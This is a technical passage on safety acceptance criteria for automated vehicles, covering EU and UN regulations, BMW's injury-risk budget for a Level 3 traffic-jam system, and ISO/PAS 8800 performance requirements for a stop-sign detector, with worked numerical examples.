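The system passes the first part, with a rate of 0.58 × 10⁻⁷ per hour against the human rate of 10⁻⁷. But it kills twice as many cyclists as human drivers do, so it fails the second part if the manufacturer examines cycle-lane scenarios separately. Grouping cyclists with pedestrians as vulnerable road users would hide this increase, because total deaths in that class fall from 40 to 38.

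Even in a narrowly defined scenario, total deaths can hide a shift in risk from occupants to cyclists. In one hypothetical scenario, a car ahead stops suddenly while a cyclist rides alongside. Human drivers mostly brake, and ten occupants and two cyclists die. The automated system swerves, and one occupant and eight cyclists die. Total deaths fall from twelve to nine, although four times as many cyclists die. The regulation's wording does not clearly exclude such a trade, because the second part refers to the risk for "the vehicle occupants and other road users" without requiring a separate result for each. However, point 2.1.1.2 of Annex II forbids giving the protection of people outside the vehicle lower priority than that of people inside it, so an authority could reject the swerving system on that ground.

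ISO 21448 addresses this more directly because its condition covers unreasonable risk to specific road users in any known scenario. It would apply to the cyclists even if the scenario as a whole had become safer. However, the manufacturer must argue what is unreasonable under ISO 21448, while the EU text compares each scenario with manual driving. That comparison makes the limit loose where human drivers do badly and very strict where they almost never crash. A system that occasionally drives into a parked fire engine in clear daylight could exceed the human rate for that scenario by a factor of a thousand and still barely change the total.

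The choice of test cases can reintroduce averaging. The adopted regulation requires vehicles travelling at up to 60 km/h in towns and on rural roads to avoid any unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h and any unobstructed cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. Above these crossing speeds, a system that can no longer avoid the collision may switch to reducing its severity, if the manufacturer shows that this makes people safer. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) and associations of cyclists and pedestrians had objected to the speeds in the draft. In its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)*, ETSC explained that the draft used average walking and cycling speeds as maximums, which left out the faster half of the population. ETSC separately criticised the draft's tests for concentrating on other vehicles although the regulation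 would allow driving in cities.

### Objections to averages, and replies

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years that a lower average is not enough. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, he and the law professor William Widen object that a net reduction in harm can hide a shift of risk onto vulnerable people. Unlike the passengers of the invented system, the cyclists did not choose to use it and do not gain from it.

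Koopman's second objection is that a good safety record does not excuse dangerous driving. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone is not excused by twenty years without a crash, and Koopman sees no reason to treat a computer differently. Authorities also recall cars for particular defects even when the model has a good overall record. Koopman and Widen therefore propose to treat safety as compliance with a set of constraints, of which total risk is only one.

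The main reply is that delay also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in 2017 that introducing automated vehicles when they are only slightly safer than the average human driver would usually save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. In the invented city, keeping the system off the road prevents 15 cyclist deaths per billion hours but results in 57 other deaths. This is a serious argument against a flat ban, but a manufacturer usually has other options. It could fix the swerving, or keep the vehicles off streets with cycle lanes until it does, and retain most of the benefit.

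Thresholds for subgroups are also harder to support with evidence. The tolerable rate for cyclists in the example is 15 per billion hours, so the zero-event test needs 200 million hours, nearly seven times as many as for the total. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that accident data by road-user group, street type and weather are also sparser than national totals. This problem affects Koopman's point about conduct less, because an assessor who sees a vehicle run a red light for no good reason can call that a defect without knowing the fatality rate.

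Rules about conduct can set absolute requirements, though. A draft UN regulation included a clause under which an automated system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, objected that this is impossible to guarantee because sensors can be blocked, road users are unpredictable and vehicles need distance to stop. It asked regulators to require the absence of unreasonable risk instead.

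### The competent and careful driver

That draft was one of two prepared under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The other became UN Regulation No. 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. Its parallel is a Global Technical Regulation that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both cover systems from Level 3 upwards, including those that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. The manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

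The UN's vehicle forum adopted No. 185 in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the text on 30 July, still as a draft. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported an earlier expected start, in about a month.

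Accounts of the two texts mention no equivalent of the EU's 10⁻⁷ threshold. According to a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, similarly notes that the parallel regulation has no single "bright-line performance metric".

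The phrase "competent and careful" excludes drunk and reckless drivers from the benchmark but does not specify how well the remaining drivers perform. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported ratifying the Global Technical Regulation but complained that the regulation's human-driver standard defines neither the baseline nor a way to demonstrate equivalence. US law requires vehicle standards to be written in objective, measurable terms. The association asked for measurable criteria for individual scenarios because the comparison with a careful driver "cannot currently be quantified".

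Delegates have discussed two ways to apply the standard. In the reference-driver approach, engineers compare the system with a modelled driver or with data from a selected population of drivers. In the behaviour-based approach, they specify what a careful driver does, such as slowing down beside a school, and check that the system does the same. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal of 31 May, would allow either approach and ask manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept in different countries. A further proposal, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would permit combinations of the two without presuming that either is better. It also asks for care in selecting and interpreting data on driver populations.

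The two approaches can lead to different judgements of the same car. Suppose an automated car passes a parked van at 36 km/h and a child steps out 8.5 metres ahead. The car takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². It would need about 9.1 metres to stop, so it hits the child at roughly 11 km/h. A reference driver at the same speed with a one-second reaction time would need 10 metres just to react, and would hit the child at full speed. The automated car is better in this comparison. But a careful driver might have slowed to 20 km/h before reaching the van and, even with the slower reaction, would have stopped within 7.8 metres, before reaching the child.

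The comparison went wrong because it began when the child appeared, after the car had set its speed. Engineers can avoid this by also giving the reference driver a careful approach speed. A behaviour-based assessment has the opposite weakness, because a car may keep every prescribed distance and speed around the cyclists it detects and still injure too many because it fails to detect others.

### One limit on the total and others on its parts

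These requirements can be written as constraints on the driving policy π. Let *p*ₛ be the number of times per hour that the vehicle meets scenario *s*, and *r*ₛ the expected number of deaths each time. If the scenarios cover all driving and do not overlap, the constraints are

$$\sum_s p_s(\pi)\, r_s(\pi) \le d, \qquad r_s(\pi) \le h_s \;\text{ for every } s, \qquad J_g(\pi) \le d_g \;\text{ for every } g .$$

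The first constraint limits total deaths per hour to *d*, for example 10⁻⁷. The second keeps the risk in each scenario at or below *h*ₛ, the human figure for that scenario. The third limits *J*_g, the expected number of deaths per hour in road-user group *g*, such as cyclists, to *d*_g. The EU's two-part demonstration corresponds to the first two constraints. The third reflects the concern for specific road users in ISO 21448, though neither text prescribes it in this form.

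The total limit is still needed alongside the scenario limits. Suppose human drivers make two difficult left turns per hour, each with a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths, and the rest of their driving adds 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The total is 10⁻⁷. A learned policy halves the risk of each turn and of all other driving, but it takes shorter routes that include eight such turns per hour. Its total is 8 × 10⁻⁸ plus 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, so it is more dangerous overall despite being safer in every scenario. The EU text does not specify whether to measure scenario risk per encounter, as here, or per hour. An hourly limit would account for the extra turns, but it would also penalise a taxi for making more of them because its customers live near difficult junctions.

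The separate limits affect which risks the algorithm reduces during training. Under a single limit on deaths, it reduces risk wherever doing so adds the least travel time. If slowing down for cyclists adds more time than keeping a longer distance from other cars, training tends to leave the cyclists' risk high. A separate limit for cyclists prevents this, provided that the simulator contains realistic cyclists and the cost function records harm to them.

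More limits also mean more tests, and a system must pass all of them to be approved. Adding tests therefore makes a good system more likely to be rejected, though it does not make it easier for a bad one to be approved. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of twenty independent tests has only a 12% chance of passing them all.

The first constraint contains a sum. In their guidance, Ciuffo and colleagues describe combining the residual risks of all scenarios into a global figure and comparing it with a threshold. But they warn that simply adding the risks up "can lead to wrong conclusions and is not suitable", because the remaining risks mostly arise in unusual, rare conditions, which a valid method has to take into account. For the simulation method, they require weights that reflect how often each scenario occurs.

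The true risks of separate scenarios add up to the total expected deaths when each is weighted by its frequency, but engineers have only estimates of those risks. Suppose a fleet drives 30 million hours without a death, and an analyst divides the record into 200 scenarios. Adding the observed deaths gives zero, which is too optimistic. If the analyst adds 95% upper bounds instead, each scenario contributes about 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and the sum is 2 × 10⁻⁵. This is 200 times the upper bound of 10⁻⁷ calculated from the whole record. The analyst should therefore use the undivided record to test the total, and keep the separate bounds for the limits on individual scenarios. Even the undivided record provides little information about a rare situation that the fleet has not yet met, so the manufacturer needs simulation or some other evidence of how often it occurs.

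## BMW's risk budget for a traffic-jam driving system

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives the 7 Series in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car alerts them. To gain approval for the system, BMW had to combine the risks of many scenarios into one total. Werling and colleagues, of BMW, two engineering firms and the Technical University of Munich, published the system's safety framework in March 2025. They set a limit on injuries per hour, divide it among the situations in which the car could hurt someone, and simulate those situations to check whether the total stays within the limit. The paper's figures illustrate the method and are not realistic values for the product.

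### Why the existing standards were not enough

When a driver is watching the road, engineers can divide the work between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A driver cannot control the car if the lane-keeping system suddenly steers hard, so ISO 26262 requires an ASIL D safeguard. A cap on steering force is enough and needs no camera or neural network. The driver corrects milder drifts, so road tests are enough to check them under ISO 21448.

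This division fails once the driver is reading a book. A simple cap cannot replace detecting a stopped car, so the perception system has to be more reliable than road tests can show. Under ISO 26262, engineers also assume that the specified function is safe. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down for potholes, they will not examine what happens when it doesn't. ISO 21448 does cover the safety of the intended function, but it only mentions the statistical methods for breaking down a risk limit for the whole car.

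Werling and colleagues also object to keeping two parallel sets of safety documents. A car may miss an obstacle because of a software bug or because of glare, and the same backup has to stop the car in either case. Their framework therefore uses a single safety concept for both. They still use ISO 26262 methods to keep bugs and hardware faults rare, and apply the statistics only to errors that remain when everything works as built.

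### A limit for each level of injury

The criterion is a positive risk balance at three levels of injury: light or worse (I1+), severe or worse (I2+), and fatal (I3). For each level *x*, the system must satisfy

$$k_s \cdot \lambda_{x,\text{system}} < \lambda_{x,\text{human}} .$$

Here λ is the number of incidents per hour and k_s is a safety factor greater than 1. The budget covers only self-inflicted crashes, not collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the system cannot prevent.

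The example assumes 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in 10⁹ hours of manual driving. The last column below includes an invented safety factor of 2.

| Injury level | Cases in 10⁹ hours | Human rate per hour | System limit if k_s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light or worse | 750 + 140 + 10 = 900 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Severe or worse | 140 + 10 = 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
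| Fatal | 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The paper works out only the middle rate, and its text wrongly labels it "slight injuries and higher".

Each injury level also counts all more severe outcomes. If the levels were separate, a system that turned severe injuries into light ones by braking earlier would raise the count of light injuries and might fail. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) had already recommended looking at major and minor injuries as well as deaths. The lower levels are also easier to test, because the zero-event test at 95% confidence takes about 3.3 million hours for the human rate of light or worse injuries and 300 million hours for the human death rate.

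In this example, human drivers in traffic jams cause deaths at a tenth of the EU's indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so a system that just met the EU figure would be ten times as deadly as the drivers it replaced. The benchmark therefore has to come from human driving in the conditions where the system operates. If engineers exclude rain from the system's operation, they also have to exclude it from the human crash data, and the limit becomes stricter if people crash less in dry weather.

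The example's simulation counts an incident once if at least one person suffers an injury of the given severity, while the human rate counts every such injury. A crash that kills three people would therefore count three times for human drivers but once for the system. For a fair comparison, real accident statistics would have to be converted from injuries to incidents.

### Dividing the limit among scenarios

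The engineers next list the traffic situations in which wrong behaviour could cause harm. At this stage they record what affects the consequences of the behaviour and ignore its causes. For instance, rain makes the car more likely to miss an obstacle, but the list needs only one entry for failing to brake, whatever the weather. This keeps the list manageable, although the engineers know of no method that can guarantee that it is complete.

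For a short-lived scenario, such as a car cutting in, the rate of injury is

$$\lambda_{i,s} = \lambda_s \cdot p_b \cdot p_c \cdot p_i .$$

λ_s is how often per hour the scenario occurs, p_b the probability that the system misbehaves in it, p_c the probability that this leads to a collision, and p_i the probability that the collision causes an injury of the level in question. Some scenarios last longer, such as following a lorry, and the system can fail at any moment during them. For these, the formula uses the share of driving time spent in the scenario, p_s, and the hourly rate of misbehaviour during that time, λ_b:

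$$\lambda_{i,s} = p_s \cdot \lambda_b \cdot p_c \cdot p_i .$$

Suppose the car follows a lorry for 30% of its driving time, a failure to brake leads to a collision half the time, and 2% of those collisions are fatal. If the scenario may contribute 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, λ_b may be at most 10⁻⁹ / (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.02), or about one failure in three million hours. (These figures are invented.)

Engineers can sometimes accept a risk without taking measures to reduce it. In one of the paper's examples, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead. The paper takes the one such fall reported on German motorways in ten years, doubles it as a precaution, and estimates a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even if the car never reacts and always hits the tree, a 10% chance of severe injury gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is 0.4% of the human rate for severe or worse injuries.

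Another option is to change the product. If the formula gives a permitted failure rate for automatic lane changes that the planned sensors could not realistically meet, the paper's advice is to leave that feature out.

If neither option works, the engineers write a safety requirement. In the paper's main example, a vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane. The vehicle ahead steers around it, and the car must brake. Fleet data show this happening once every 50 hours, so λ_s is 0.02 per hour. A car that does not react always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. With no reaction at all, the rate would be 0.002 deaths per hour. The authors allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate, and solve for the probability of misbehaviour:

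$$p_b = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 1.0 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7} .$$

The car may therefore fail to react in one encounter out of two million.

ISO 26262 does not allow this number to be translated directly into an integrity level. The scenario has to be graded as E2, C3 and S3, which gives ASIL B. The grade would be the same whether the car had five such hazards or fifty, although a positive risk balance depends on their combined risk. The paper favours a future standard that links integrity levels to permitted failure rates, as IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard, already does.

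The shares are provisional. If one scenario turns out harder than expected, the engineers can give it part of another's share, within limits. Scenarios also affect each other, because a system that brakes more readily for real obstacles may brake falsely more often throughout the drive.

### How redundancy reduces the testing

To estimate p_b at 5 × 10⁻⁷ by testing the complete car, engineers would need about two million encounters without a failure, which would take 100 million hours on the road. Even that would fall short of 95% confidence, because a car exactly at the limit would have no failures in two million encounters 37% of the time.

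The proposed design instead has three separate channels, based on camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The car brakes if at least two of them request it. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters the channels miss the obstacle zero, one and two times. The authors estimate each failure probability as the number of misses plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two, so that a clean record never gives an estimate of zero. If the channels fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same obstacle is the chance that all three do, plus the chances that exactly two do:

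$$p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3) + p_1p_3(1-p_2) + p_2p_3(1-p_1) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5} .$$

Testing the complete car would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss to support the same estimate, which is still 22 times the permitted probability. By the same formula, about 2,450 encounters without a miss on any channel would lower the estimate to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The saving depends on the channels failing independently. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, two or more channels miss the same obstacle about three times in a million. If 5% of each channel's misses come from a shared cause that makes all three miss the same obstacle, the joint failures rise to about 53 in a million. Training the channels on separate datasets helps, but Werling and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell a stationary object from the background with either radar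 or lidar. They reduce the problem by measuring performance separately for each scenario, but concede that the remaining dependence is difficult to estimate from such rare failures.

### Simulating the total

Multiplying average probabilities can give the wrong result even when each average is correct. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance, so the two problems tend to occur together. A Bayesian network therefore replaces the simple product. It is a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with a probability distribution for each. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws thousands of random cases from the network.

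For the partly blocked lane, each case has a speed, a position and angle for the obstacle, and a detection distance for each channel. Suppose the car is travelling at 58 km/h (16 m/s) and the channels detect the obstacle at 60, 20 and 12 metres. Two must agree, so the car requests braking at 20 metres. A reaction delay of 0.3 seconds and a small control error use up 5 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² over the remaining 15 metres, the car hits the obstacle at

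$$\sqrt{16^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 15} \approx 6.8 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 24 km/h. An injury model then uses the impact speed and the vehicles' masses to estimate the chance that somebody in either vehicle is hurt. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded this late detection as a complete miss, even though braking removed more than half of the speed.

Customers' cars supply data on how often scenarios occur and what they look like, but they have older sensors, so a smaller development fleet measures how well the new sensors perform. Engineers re-enact rare scenarios on a test track, under conditions drawn from the customer data. They take injury probabilities from accident records and crash simulations. The authors recommend keeping the validation data away from the developers so that nobody tunes the system to it.

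Experts suggest which conditions might matter, and designed experiments test their suggestions. In one illustration with artificial data, engineers varied four factors one at a time over 100 trials and missed the effect of the obstacle's angle. When they tested every combination, using 96 trials, they found both that effect and the angle's interaction with speed.

The simulation of 100,000 cases gives a 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ probability of severe or worse injury per encounter. At 0.02 encounters per hour, that is 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. The human rate for all scenarios is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so this one scenario uses 7.5 times the entire budget.

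In the sensitivity analysis, speed affects the result most, because faster cars detect the obstacle later and need longer to stop. More accurate brake control would hardly help. The engineers could shorten the sensors' reaction delay, but that delay filters out false alarms. Lowering the system's top speed would make the system unavailable too often. In the fleet data, obstacles of this kind typically appeared when the neighbouring lane was congested, so the revised system limits how much faster the car may travel than the traffic beside it. The limit is chosen so that the total meets the criterion, but the paper does not give the resulting rate.

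The simulation's 95% interval, about ±20%, covers only the randomness of drawing cases, not errors from a wrong model, a missing scenario or a shared weakness in the sensors. Field data could reveal such errors, but the authors publish no figures and report only that the product is performing within expected norms. If 10,000 cars each used the system for 100 hours a year, it would take 20 years without a severe injury to show at 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. BMW is unlikely to collect that much data from this product. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW introduced the €6,000 option in March 2024 and dropped it from the 2026 facelift of the 7 Series, citing low demand and limited benefit to customers.

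### Budgets for types of crash

Five years earlier, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, had proposed dividing the budget by what the car hits. Their norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injuries or deaths. Engineers then define incident types, for example a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h, and give each type a frequency limit. For every consequence class *j*, the contributions of all incident types *k* must satisfy

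$$\sum_k f_{j,k} < f_j^{\text{acceptable}} .$$

In one example, 70% of those low-speed collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. If the collisions occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, they use 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour of the light-injury budget and 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour of the moderate-injury budget.

Engineers can make a list of incident types complete by definition, because every collision involves some kind of object at some speed, but they have no such guarantee for a list of scenarios. They still have to analyse scenarios when they design the car, because a limit on slow collisions with cyclists, for example, does not identify the situations that cause them. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) applies such an analysis to pedestrians, dividing the average time between encounters by the minimum permitted average time between accidents.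 If pedestrians appear every 10 hours and the norm permits one accident in 10⁸ hours, the car is allowed to hit at most one in 10⁷ of the pedestrians it meets.

Warg and colleagues also include frightening near misses, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h. They recognise that the split is partly an ethical decision, and write that hardly anyone would accept a budget that assigned all deaths to children because children were harder to avoid, even if the total were low.

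### Three constraints on one policy

For a learned policy π, BMW's criterion becomes three constraints that must hold at the same time. Let *D* be the set of short-lived scenarios and *C* the set of continuous ones. For each injury level *x* (light or worse, severe or worse, fatal),

$$\sum_{s \in D} \lambda_s\, p_{b,s}\, p_{c,s}\, p_{x,s} \;+\; \sum_{s \in C} p_s\, \lambda_{b,s}\, p_{c,s}\, p_{x,s} \;<\; \frac{\lambda_{x,\text{human}}}{k_s} .$$

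The *s* in k_s stands for safety and does not refer to a scenario. Every quantity on the left can depend on π.

Three constraints are needed because the strictest limit differs between scenarios. The table shows how many collisions per hour would be permitted in each of two scenarios if each were allotted a tenth of the human rate at every level. All injury probabilities are invented except the 10% chance of death in the blocked lane.

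| | Light or worse | Severe or worse | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario's share per hour | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Blocked lane: chance of injury per collision | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Blocked lane: collisions permitted per hour | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | **10⁻⁸** |
| False braking: chance of injury per collision | 20% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| False braking: collisions permitted per hour | **4.5 × 10⁻⁷** | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |

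The limit on deaths is the binding constraint in the blocked-lane scenario, while the limit on light injuries is the binding constraint for false braking. If only deaths were constrained, the policy could cause 22 times as many false-braking collisions as the light-injury limit permits. Combining deaths and injuries into a single weighted total would allow the policy to offset additional deaths by causing fewer light injuries.

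The constraints apply only to the sums, so a developer must separately add any limit on a single scenario, such as the one in the EU's second test.

λ_s changes with the policy, as exposure does in Annex C, and Warg and colleagues give this dependence as a main reason for abandoning fixed exposure figures. It matters less for a system that stays in its lane and follows the traffic, but it remains. Even the rate of trees falling in front of the car depends on the gap it leaves to the vehicle ahead, and a larger gap may lead more drivers to cut in. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues propose in *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs* that the car assess its compliance with the norm while driving and adjust how cautiously it drives based on the result.

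### Crashes that other drivers cause

BMW's rule of counting only crashes the automated car causes is reasonable when an inattentive driver hits the car while it is standing in a queue. The rule can also match the human benchmark. A two-car collision involves two drivers, but usually only one causes it, and accident statistics count it once. Dividing all such collisions by all hours driven therefore gives roughly the rate at which a driver causes them. If every collision involving the automated car counted, the standard would be about twice as strict.

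But the rule leaves out most of the rear-end crashes that automated cars have. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined American crashes that involved a towed vehicle, a deployed airbag or at least an evident injury. Driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. Among human-driven cars, the two types of crash were equally common.

These proportions do not show whether automated cars are hit more often than human-driven ones, which could happen if they brake abruptly. Jang sees no sign of this effect, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact no more often than human-driven cars (52% against 65%). But a car hit while braking abruptly would often still be moving, so this comparison cannot rule the effect out.

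Crash rates provide better evidence. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless taxis rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. For that fleet, excluding crashes in which the taxi was rear-ended does not hide an increase in harm, but it does make the improvement look larger. If human drivers hit others and get hit equally often, Waymo's overall rate of rear-end crashes was about 66% lower than theirs, compared with 91% when only crashes in which the taxi hit another vehicle are counted. The study is also weak evidence of how drivers behave behind an automated car in a motorway jam, because the taxis operate in cities.

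A different system could pass BMW's test and still make the roads more dangerous. Suppose that, in 10⁹ hours, human drivers cause 150 crashes with severe injuries and get hit in another 150. An automated system causes 60 but brakes so abruptly that other vehicles hit it in another 270. It meets the criterion even with a safety factor of 2, but it is involved in 330 severe crashes, compared with 300 for the human drivers.

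BMW's wording excludes only collisions that the system cannot prevent, so it might count some of this system's collisions, since gentler braking would have prevented them. The result depends on how strictly engineers apply that condition. The same question arises when the driver ignores a request to take over and the car stops in its lane, as the framework's example system is designed to do. Another driver who then hits the car may have been inattentive, but the system created the obstacle. Werling and colleagues treat frequent stops of this kind as relevant to safety and suggest that a dedicated team analyse all such stops.

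The annex to ISO 21448 takes the opposite approach for emergency braking by limiting collisions in which another car hits the braking car from behind. Warg and colleagues go further and include "induced incidents", in which the automated car's behaviour leads to a crash between other road users.

The choice matters even more in training. If crashes that others cause aren't penalized, training gives the policy no incentive to leave room for their mistakes, and the policy can save time by braking late and hard. A developer could replay each simulated crash with different actions and penalize the policy if any of those actions would have avoided the crash. A simpler safeguard is to add a constraint that others hit the car no more often than they hit human-driven cars on the same roads and in the same traffic.

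## A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

BMW's framework produces limits such as one failure to react in two million encounters with a blocked lane. ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to turn such limits into requirements for a vehicle's AI components that a machine-learning team can train and test a network against. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body, follows the standard's steps for a camera-based traffic-sign detector.

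### What the document requires

Vehicle engineers first allocate safety requirements to the AI system, such as a limit on missed signs. The AI developers define the input space, which covers the driving conditions and the form of the data, such as image resolution. They then refine the allocated requirements into AI safety requirements and trace each one to an allocated requirement or a possible cause of errors. They derive the data requirements from these AI safety requirements.

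Verification checks the trained component against the AI safety requirements, and validation checks whether the component meets the allocated requirements once it is in the vehicle. An assurance argument connects this evidence to the claim that the AI system is safe enough. If the component meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the developers must report this to the vehicle engineers, who can restrict where the car drives or add another safeguard.

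ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on metrics and threshold design, another on the role of quantitative targets, and an annex of typical performance metrics. But ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for it to set detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Each project team therefore has to justify its own thresholds. Hazard and risk analysis is also outside the document's scope, so the team has to look elsewhere for the breakdown of the vehicle's risk limit that Werling and colleagues find missing.

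ISO is revising ISO/PAS 8800. It first considered replacing the document with a two-part PAS but abandoned both proposals, including *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which ended on 16 March 2026. A full standard is now in the work programme, and ISO plans later parts on specific methods such as machine learning. Work on two supporting technical reports began in June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists them as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

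### The permitted number of missed signs

Hawkins begins with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles but doesn't give the number. He leaves that to an analysis under ISO 26262, although that standard excludes errors that occur without a fault. Werling and colleagues describe this gap.

Engineers would have to derive the limit on missed signs from the acceptable rate of collisions. In an invented example, a car meets 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles. When it misses one and drives on, another vehicle is crossing 10% of the time, and the two collide in 20% of those cases, so one missed sign in 50 leads to a collision. If the acceptance criterion permits one such collision per ten million miles, the car may miss one sign every 200,000 miles, or one in every 40,000 signs. A limit of one missed sign per 1,000 miles would allow a collision every 50,000 miles.

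### From signs to video frames

The detector processes video one frame at a time, so it has many chances to find each sign. Hawkins's first requirement for the component is that it correctly detects a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

The figures depend on the frame rate, the number of detections the car needs before it acts, its top speed and its braking in bad conditions. Hawkins names these factors without giving values or a calculation. A car that brakes gently at 3 m/s² can stop within the 80 metres only from speeds below about 79 km/h, even if it starts braking at the first frame.

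The 95% rule is harder to interpret, because detectors that satisfy it can miss signs at very different rates. At 50 km/h and 10 frames a second, the car moves 1.4 metres between frames, and the sign is in range for about 57 frames. If errors are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing the sign in all 57 is 0.05⁵⁷, or about 10⁻⁷⁴. If errors are fully correlated, for instance because a branch hides some signs completely, the detector misses one sign in 20.

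| How the errors occur | Frames with a correct detection | Signs missed in every frame | Missed signs per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 95% | practically none | practically 0 |
| One sign in 200 is never detected, and the other errors are independent | 95% | 1 in 200 | 1 |
| One sign in 20 is never detected, and there are no other errors | 95% | 1 in 20 | 10 |

If every approach has the same number of frames, the rule at least guarantees that the detector completely misses no more than 5% of signs. This guarantee fails when speeds vary. A car crawling towards a sign at 10 km/h records 288 frames over the same 80 metres. If half of all approaches are this slow, a detector can miss 30% of the signs that the car approaches at 50 km/h, which is 15% of all signs, and still be correct in 95% of frames. The slow approaches supply most of the frames even though the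 fast ones are more dangerous. Counting each approach once would avoid this problem.

The second requirement limits false detections, which can cause needless braking. Its wording is ambiguous, but Hawkins appears to allow false detections in at most 1% of frames without a stop sign. At 10 frames a second, this is up to 360 false detections an hour, so the car cannot brake for every one. If it waits for three detections in a row and the errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one every 28 hours. But an advertising board that resembles a stop sign will fool the detector in frame after frame, so waiting removes almost none of those errors. Hawkins mentions that the car could also use its GPS position to judge whether a stop sign is likely.

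*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty with units. Its example is a component that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is permitted. The component must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It updates its confidence at least five times a second, so if each update counts as a classification, 99% accuracy allows about 1,800 errors in ten hours. The two limits agree only if a single false classification can last six minutes, which is 1% of ten hours.

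The paper proposes checking the thresholds by estimating the resulting risk in tests, comparing it with a vehicle-level target such as 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre, and tightening the thresholds if the risk is too high. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so the component would meet that target only if no more than one in 1,000 false classifications led to an undesired event.

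### From frames to a single score

Hawkins's third requirement is that the system locate a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. He then combines all three into one requirement, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90.

The metric has several ingredients. Recall is the share of the signs present that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real signs. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps sufficiently with the box that a human labeller drew. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. The detector also attaches a confidence to each box. As engineers lower the confidence at which they accept a box, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve,

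$$\mathrm{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr ,$$

where *p*(*r*) is the precision at recall *r*. The mAP is the mean of this value over all object classes. With stop signs as the only class, it is the same as the average precision.

A detector can have an average precision of 0.90 and still fail the first requirement. One that finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90, but it misses twice as many frames as the 95% rule allows. Another that finds every sign, but has one false detection in ten at every level of recall, also scores 0.90. The car would tend to drive through stop signs with the first detector and brake unnecessarily with the second. The score also covers all confidence settings, but the car will use only one.

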